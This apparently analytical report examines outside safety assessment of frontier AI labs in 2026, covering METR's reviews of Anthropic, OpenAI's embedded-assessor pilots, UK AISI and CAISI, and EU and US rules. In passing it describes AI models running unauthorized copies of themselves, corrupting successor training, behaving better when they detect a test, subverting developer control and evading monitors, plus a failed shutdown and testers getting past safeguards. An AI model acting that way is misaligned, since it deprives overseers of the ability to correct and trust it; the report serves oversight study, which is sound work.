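Some critics argue that voluntary evaluations help the labs more than the public. They say a lab gets free expert testing and a reputation for openness, while the assessor gets access it is afraid to lose. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The critics add that assessors' staff often come from the labs, and that testing for danger makes outsiders prove a model is unsafe when the lab should have to prove it is safe.

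METR's record is evidence against the claim that assessors lose access when they criticize a lab publicly. In May 2026, METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. From August, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the assessment of its research, and in October it began giving METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic may have reasoned that an assessor known to criticize it would be more believable when the two agreed. But this is one lab's reaction to fairly mild criticism, and another lab might react differently to a report that threatened a major release.

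The May review also weakens the complaint about the burden of proof. METR concluded that Anthropic had not supported its claim that Opus 4.6 was safe, and it could make that criticism without showing that the model was dangerous. However, METR had no power to make Anthropic produce better evidence before it released another model.

The critics have a stronger case about the limits of METR's disagreements. METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning in May and its treatment of a threshold in November, but both times it accepted that the risk was low. METR may have been right about that. These cases show that an assessor can publish criticism that a lab can tolerate, but not what would happen if METR concluded that a lab must stop. Apollo Research came closer to testing this when it advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic published that advice only after training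 the model further.

Critics also say that evaluations are pointless unless a law requires someone to act on the results. This objection was stronger before California and the EU adopted rules for frontier models, though California's law still lets companies choose their own risk thresholds. Supporters reply that legislators can more easily require assessments if competent assessors already exist. Both may be right, since voluntary work can develop assessment methods but doesn't provide enforcement.

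Someone other than a lab's management can invite an assessor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz urged the trust to request a review at least for the next report. METR still reviewed two sections of the August report, under agreements with Anthropic. A request from the trust might have made METR less dependent on the goodwill of the managers whose work it was judging, although the trust is itself part of Anthropic's governance.

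### Disagreement that never gets published

Readers of a published disagreement can tell that the lab tolerated that criticism, but not how many others the lab blocked or the assessor never wrote down.

Suppose an assessor completes 20 reviews, 8 of them critical. If labs silently block 5 of the critical ones, the public sees 12 favorable reviews and 3 critical ones, so 20% of the published reviews are critical, compared with 40% of all reviews. The three critical reviews might also make the assessor look free to publish what it likes. If the assessor had announced all 20 reviews at the start, readers would at least know that 5 were missing. Anthropic supported this kind of disclosure by letting METR discuss the May review while it was under way, whereas the silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report worked against it.

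An assessor that expects a lab to object may soften a claim or avoid a subject before the lab reads the draft, and announcing the lab's review does not reveal those changes. METR's statements that a lab made no redactions, or that METR's conclusions did not change, cover only the lab's review of a finished text. METR has admitted that its relationships with labs affected its writing in the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation. Those admissions count in favor of its honesty. Readers cannot tell whether an assessor that discloses nothing has made more compromises than METR.

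Publishing the underlying evidence helps because readers can then notice if an assessor's conclusions are too mild. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should not have to trust an assessor's judgment on difficult questions, and that published evidence makes it harder for labs to get away with hiring overly friendly assessors. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

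Cotra later used that freedom to state a firmer view than METR's reviewers had. METR had said it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold. After reading METR's assessment of the company's progress up to October, Cotra wrote, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The later evidence may explain the firmer wording. Anthropic's redactions prevented outsiders from fully checking this.

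## Do assessors placed inside labs achieve both?

When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, it worked only from the company's internal version of the report, as Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed. A reviewer in that position can spot a weak argument but has little chance of finding a problem the lab left out of the report. An assessor placed inside the lab can look through its records, question its staff and follow up on surprises. If the lab also gives up control over the conclusions, the assessor's work might be both highly relevant and fairly independent. Anthropic and OpenAI began trying this in autumn 2026.

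### Risks that tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outside assessors often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests miss serious risks.

- A model can do harm while only the lab's employees are using it. It might run copies of itself without permission, for example, or corrupt the training of its successor.
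- Much of the risk depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm.
- A model may recognize a test and behave better than usual. An assessor with records of the model's ordinary work can check whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 support the argument. Apollo points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development than the stage outsiders usually test. A test of a finished model also would not have revealed the filtering gap or the failed shutdown behind the September internet incident.

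Apollo was preparing to become an embedded assessor when it wrote this, so it had a stake in the conclusion. Being inside a lab is also not enough to prevent such incidents, since OpenAI's own staff were already there. An embedded outsider might add a willingness to ask questions that employees overlook or avoid, and a right to tell the public the answers.

### The pledges of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

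The essay also proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would check whether the lab followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, compared it to placing supervisors inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other labs. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the full pledge, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the commitment as permanent.

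Anthropic's own reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei said they were not enough because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Sam Altman of OpenAI responded the same day, calling employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). NPR describes his statement as a vow that OpenAI would provide this access. "Employee-like" is a loose standard, because a researcher on a lab's training team can see things that a lawyer or salesperson there can't.

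On September 22, OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to test and seven principles for them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that the lab should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

### What the labs agreed to

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving six METR employees this access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which had less access and narrower rights to publish, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

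OpenAI announced pilots with four assessors on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each of them a separate subject.

- **Apollo Research** will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
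- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organizations also have a preliminary agreement for a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on scoring.
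- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor training runs and find faults in them.

The table compares the main terms.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people from METR | Six people from Apollo; OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce; METR's first phase covers one training run |
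| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring data, depending on the assessment |
| Contact with employees | About 15 interviews in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research | Apollo can talk to approved employees, but must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Payment | None to METR, which gets free model use | None to Transluce, which gets free computing; METR does not take money from labs |
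| Control over publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays; Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally |

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the September pledges. It has no end date, and METR can investigate subjects nobody had in mind at the start. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners and valued their investigations, but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a later, weaker promise, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

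None of OpenAI's pilots has produced a public report yet. Transluce's six weeks of access were not due to start until early December, so for now outsiders can judge only the terms of the pilots.

### The limits on Transluce's report

Transluce has described its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and says its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also examine selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases.

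Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce plans to report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. These disclosures are a useful protection because a lab could restrict an assessor through small refusals that outsiders would otherwise never notice.

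The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the withheld share in the earlier calculation about access and withheld findings is 100% for these models. A main reason to embed assessors is that models can be dangerous before release, yet Transluce's public report will cover only released ones. If Transluce examined a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back for safety reasons, the public would not learn from Transluce how the model behaved.

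Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. Reporting to the committee could make the work highly relevant, because directors would hear about a serious problem even if OpenAI's managers wanted to play it down. But the public could not tell whether the committee had received a warning and ignored it.

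Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access than in the pilot, though they haven't settled the details. The restricted pilot will be easier to defend if the later assessment does have fewer restrictions.

### Conversations with employees

Critics of the pilots have focused on assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees "tell you what you're missing." Von Arx also said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, so they can't see how employees discuss problems among themselves.

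Apollo's rules cover whom it can meet and what it can publish. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for this rule, since employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it has confirmed. But some of the most valuable things an employee could tell an assessor are those the company would least like to confirm. If an engineer said that managers had ignored an alarm, and no document supported the claim, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

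OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These replies do not contradict the criticism, because access can be deep on a few subjects and still be much narrower than an employee's.

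Apollo can at least discuss its limits openly, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Apollo plans two reports, each listing questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavorable.

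### Accenture and Goodfire

Some of the new assessors have commercial ties to the labs that go beyond access and free model use. Accenture, for example, is a business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to help large organizations adopt Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on it.

Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, so it could meet this standard and still have a conflict of interest, because it sells services built on Claude and a harsh public finding about the model could alarm its customers. Accenture could be a useful evaluator despite this, since a firm that puts AI into large companies may know a lot about how safeguards fail in practice. But a favorable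 report from it would carry less weight than one from a body with no commercial interest in Claude.

Goodfire's position is different because OpenAI may have wanted to buy it. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a financial reason to stay on good terms with its host.

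The purpose of Goodfire's work matters more than the reported offer. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and welcomes it as extra help. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation, which adds expertise the lab lacks. Goodfire could improve a model's safety considerably without giving the public an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

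### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic, published on November 5, is the best available evidence on what assessors inside labs can achieve. It only partly tests the new arrangement, because METR began on August 12, a month before Amodei's pledge, and finished on October 29, two weeks after Anthropic announced employee-like access. But METR had far more time and information than for most of its earlier work with labs.

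Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of its own models. Over 11 weeks, staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and use of AI. This was a little more than half a year of work for one person. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

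METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range from other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
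| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A speed of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in a year, by the standard of the earlier period. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

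METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for about 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. This assumes that the causes add up, which may not be true. METR called its judgment substantially uncertain and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. According to Mowshowitz, it also saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the pace from increasing further.

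News reports simplified the result. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than open-ended ones. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed with the estimate.

The assessment was relevant to Amodei's proposal to slow down, because nobody could verify a promise to slow down without a way to measure the pace. METR's access also gave it a better answer than outsiders could have got from public benchmark scores, which reveal little about how a lab uses its unreleased models. But Anthropic still decided what to do about the result, and METR had no authority to act on it.

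### What readers must take on trust

Because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, readers have to trust both organizations on several points.

Readers who cannot see the redacted evidence must trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR wrote that much of this evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what to make of it. Another expert might have read the same documents and reached a different conclusion.

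Readers also have to trust that Anthropic showed METR a complete and accurate picture. METR could compare data with interviews, so it had far more opportunity than an ordinary outsider to notice something missing. But 15 interviews cover a tiny part of a company with thousands of employees, and Anthropic produced the internal records METR relied on.

Finally, readers have to accept Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is plausible here because the most convincing evidence that a method speeds up AI research might also teach competitors to use it, and Amodei said he wanted to avoid faster progress across the industry. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, so the public can't tell how much of the missing text a more safety-minded company would have released.

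The public therefore gained less from the access than METR did. METR could say that it had seen the evidence, including the redacted parts, and still thought the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. That would have told a policymaker a good deal if they already trusted METR, but little if they had no view of its competence.

### Friends, small teams and revocable access

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The criticism dates from September 16, before Anthropic announced its terms or METR published its assessment, but most of it still applies.

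One complaint is that assessors have personal ties to lab staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

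Gyges also traces financial connections. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR recently received $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research organization RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

These connections do not show that METR softened anything, and its published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that it is willing to disagree. But friendship could still influence which questions an assessor asks or how much weight it gives a colleague's explanation, and neither effect would be visible in a report. A public review of conflicts would take few resources compared with the rest of the program.

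The complaint that there are too few assessors is harder to answer. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR's November assessment shows that a small team can study one important question thoroughly, but not that six people could check a whole lab's compliance with its safety commitments. Apollo's team of six at OpenAI has a similar problem, although its narrower scope makes the job more manageable.

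Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, because they work for the government and a bank cannot send them away. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR's staff know this. Anthropic could have signed an agreement that gave an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

A public commitment makes it embarrassing for a lab to expel its assessors. Anthropic, which had a veto over METR's October review, has also given up that right for METR's embedded assessments. A lab could still discourage an assessor without expelling it, by answering questions slowly, moving discussions elsewhere or redacting a little more each time.

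None of the assessors presents embedding as a complete solution. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency, accountability and oversight, and it plans to continue its fully public research and incident investigations. This seems right, especially since Transluce is not allowed to report on internal-only models.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

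Even an assessor with broad access needs employees who feel safe talking to it. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Koch writes that OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," and that the dismissals reportedly concerned information shared with evaluators.

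The researchers dispute this, saying they did not believe their dealings with outside parties went beyond what their jobs required. Wang described accidentally opening an executive's email, which an OpenAI error had left accessible, and reporting it within minutes. Balesni had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable. Balesni said the explanation for the firing was that OpenAI had lost trust in an employee who was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations."

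Koch and colleagues, who wrote the commentary, help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. They say OpenAI repeated its accusation without giving further evidence. A company needs to protect confidential information, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while helping a legitimate investigation. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what each researcher shared, with whom, and what the rules allowed at the time.

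The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is true. Someone who has seen a colleague lose a job after contact with assessors may decide to say only what is safe. OpenAI's list of approved employees could help here, because people on it know they have permission to talk. But it leaves out employees whom nobody thought to approve, including those who know about a problem that OpenAI's managers haven't noticed. Written protection for anyone who answers an assessor's questions in good faith would address the fear more directly.

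### Evidence before certification

Most of these plans have the assessor check a lab's claims. Cotra argues that this is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass the test. Labs' safety claims are also too vague for anyone to prove or disprove, and no lab has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions.

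An assessor who certified such a claim could therefore make people more confident than the science justifies. Cotra would rather have assessors work like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for many kinds of evidence, and publishing as much of it as possible. Shared technical standards could come later, once people agree on what the current risks are and how well existing safeguards work.

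Cotra expects published evidence to help the labs as well as outsiders. Social and legal barriers make it hard for labs to share details privately, so they learn mainly from one another's public documents, which rarely contain enough detail to copy a safety method. Publication would also bring in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster AI development than lab employees do.

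Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this ideal. It explained the methods, though not the prompts or code, and she wrote that a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as its investigators. Readers of the November assessment could see much less of the most important evidence, even though Anthropic had given METR more time and broader access than OpenAI had for the Hugging Face investigation.

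An assessor can give its best judgment and also publish the evidence, as METR tried to do in both investigations. This answers one objection to Cotra's approach, which is that governments and labs have to make decisions, such as whether to allow a release, before the science and its methods are settled. The harder problem is that some evidence is dangerous to publish or valuable to competitors, and Cotra accepts that redactions will prevent complete transparency.

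OpenAI's pilots differ in how well they fit this approach. Apollo's begins with four claims, one of which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. That is very hard to verify, since Apollo might find no attempts only because the model hid them well. METR's pilot is more open-ended, because METR can choose what to look for within the selected training run and change its methods as it learns. If METR finds a new kind of failure, the finding's value to outside scientists will depend on how much of the evidence OpenAI lets METR publish.

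## Do government institutes and legal duties do better?

Governments seem well placed to combine relevance with independence. An embedded assessor can stay only as long as the lab wants it there, but a government institute doesn't need a lab's money, and a law could make a lab accept assessors it would not have invited. However, the two best-known institutes still test unreleased models by agreement with the labs, and American laws on frontier models leave outside assessment optional.

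### Two institutes without legal powers

UK AISI and CAISI, which both date from late 2023, test what frontier models can do in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and try to get past the models' safeguards. UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of NIST, within the US Commerce Department. No statute sets out the duties of either institute, so each government could redirect or close its own without passing a law.

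CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. METR raised commitments in 2026 worth nearly five times CAISI's annual funding, though these may cover several years.

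Access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. CAISI's predecessor signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and CAISI signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed a description of the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. Neither institute can order a lab to hand over a model, postpone a release or fix a flaw. Both can test open-weight models without a lab's permission because anyone can download them.

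The institutes used to publish more about named American models. In late 2024 they issued joint reports on tests of one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. UK AISI now gives labs its detailed findings and publishes selectively. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models but described general trends, without a verdict on each model.

In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

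Since the halt began, NIST has still announced a joint exercise with UK AISI and evaluations of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. But it has announced no new evaluation of a named American model, so Americans can learn more from their government about Chinese models than about the American models most of them use.

### Weaknesses that labs fixed

The best evidence that the institutes are useful is that labs have strengthened safeguards after the institutes tested them. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that CAISI and UK AISI had tested early versions of the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before it released those models. Most of the resulting fixes closed particular gaps, but one finding led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguard system.

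OpenAI published a similar account the same month. UK AISI had begun testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, enforcement changes and further training of its filters. OpenAI did not say which fixes it had finished before each launch. CAISI's best-known finding at OpenAI came from tests of ChatGPT Agent after its release, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

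OpenAI gave UK AISI much more than a customer would get, including unreleased versions of its safeguards, models trained not to refuse requests, and the reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations. This helped testers work out which layer of protection had failed, which outsiders with only black-box access usually can't do.

UK AISI's trends report contains some evidence that this kind of work makes models harder to misuse. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to do the same for a model released six months later. They still succeeded against every system they tested. Labs were also improving their safeguards for other reasons, so the institutes' work explains at most part of the increase in time.

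In 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. The difference may reflect UK AISI's greater resources, or CAISI may have reported findings that the labs did not publish.

In these cases, as in METR's review of the gpt-oss tests, an assessor improved part of the work and the lab kept control of the release. The cases show that government testers can be highly relevant to the engineers who build safeguards. But they provide no evidence that either institute has stopped a release, and the public learned of most of the fixes from the labs.

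### Pressure from governments and money from labs

A government institute also has to be independent of the government, which may want to attract AI companies, punish one of them, or avoid bad news about a national industry.

Both governments changed their institute's name and mandate in 2025. In February, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government, according to slides by NIST (2025). NIST's most recent announcements use the name "CAISSI" instead. An agency that helps companies can also test their products, but it has less reason to publish results that embarrass them.

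CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reports that it did so after officials realized Burns had worked for Anthropic. A rule against hiring testers from labs might protect independence, but Transformer notes that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Axios reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director then took over temporarily.

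Political direction may also have affected CAISI's work on Chinese models. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing information on content manipulation in those models. Khanna opposes the administration, but Budd, who belongs to a different party, made a compatible complaint.

UK AISI has been more stable and has closer ties to people in power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. These ties give its findings a direct route to decision-makers, but they could also make it harder for the institute to publish findings that contradict government policy. The department that runs UK AISI also promotes AI investment, and it signed cooperation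 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

Labs help fund some of UK AISI's work. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI had promised £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also backed it. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the choice of projects.

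UK AISI has an interest in keeping the Alignment Project's donors, and it tests models made by several of them. This conflict of interest is weaker than the one a fee from a lab would create, because the fund's money does not pay for the tests. It is more like the conflict created by the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio's Detection division. Publishing how UK AISI separates its fundraising from its testing would help readers judge how serious the conflict is.

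### A duty to be assessed and a duty to disclose

A law can require a lab to undergo an outside assessment, or only to disclose whether one took place. A lab could satisfy the second kind of law by stating publicly that nobody outside the company had tested its model.

The EU Code of Practice, drafted under the leadership of independent academics, comes closest to giving labs a duty to be assessed. Labs that sign its safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models for each serious risk the chapter covers, except in two cases.

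- **A similar model.** A lab can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It has to compare the models' risks, test scores and design to show this.
- **No evaluator.** A lab can also go ahead if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

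Both exceptions could help a reluctant lab. The lab is the first to judge whether two models are similar. A search for assessors might fail because few are qualified, or because the lab offered terms that good ones would not accept. But a lab that uses an exception must justify it to the European Commission's AI Office, which can disagree.

The results go mainly to the AI Office. A lab's submission must include any available reports by outside evaluators, but the lab has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The regulator may therefore be well informed while other researchers can't check the evidence.

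The EU's AI Act also gives the Commission legal powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's information is inadequate or if it is investigating a serious risk. It can demand access, including to source code, and fine a company that refuses. These powers apply even to companies that did not sign the Code. They took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well they work.

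California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, was amended to follow California's approach more closely. Early drafts of both laws required regular independent audits, but legislators dropped that requirement.

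Disclosure can still put pressure on labs, because a customer or journalist can compare a lab that used three assessors with one that used none. But if a lab discloses only that outsiders took part, readers won't know who chose the scope or whether the lab could veto the report.

The draft Great American AI Act, a federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go further. According to Transformer, frontier companies would need an auditor licensed by CAISI, but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The bill would also authorize $100 million for CAISI. Its sponsors had not introduced it when Transformer described it, and it had lost most Democrats' support because it would limit state AI laws. A more modest bill would write CAISI's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

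| Rule | Must outsiders assess the model? | Must the lab disclose whether they did? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | Yes, to the AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, publicly |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Yes, publicly |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Yes, by a licensed auditor | Not settled, since the bill is a draft |

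### The June executive order

The US federal government took a different course on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to those models.

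Under the order, this access lasts for up to 30 days before a model is released to "other trusted partners," whom the government helps choose and who may get the model before the public does. The government could therefore receive a model more than 30 days before its public release, although news reports often describe the period as up to 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo.

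The order is narrower than the institutes' work because its testing process covers only cyber capabilities. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. It gives the main roles to security agencies and the Treasury, while the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, has only a consulting role. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

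The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory license. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Ten days later, the government used a different power to take two models off the market.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the Commerce Department's action as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

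The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including some from other companies, could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report.

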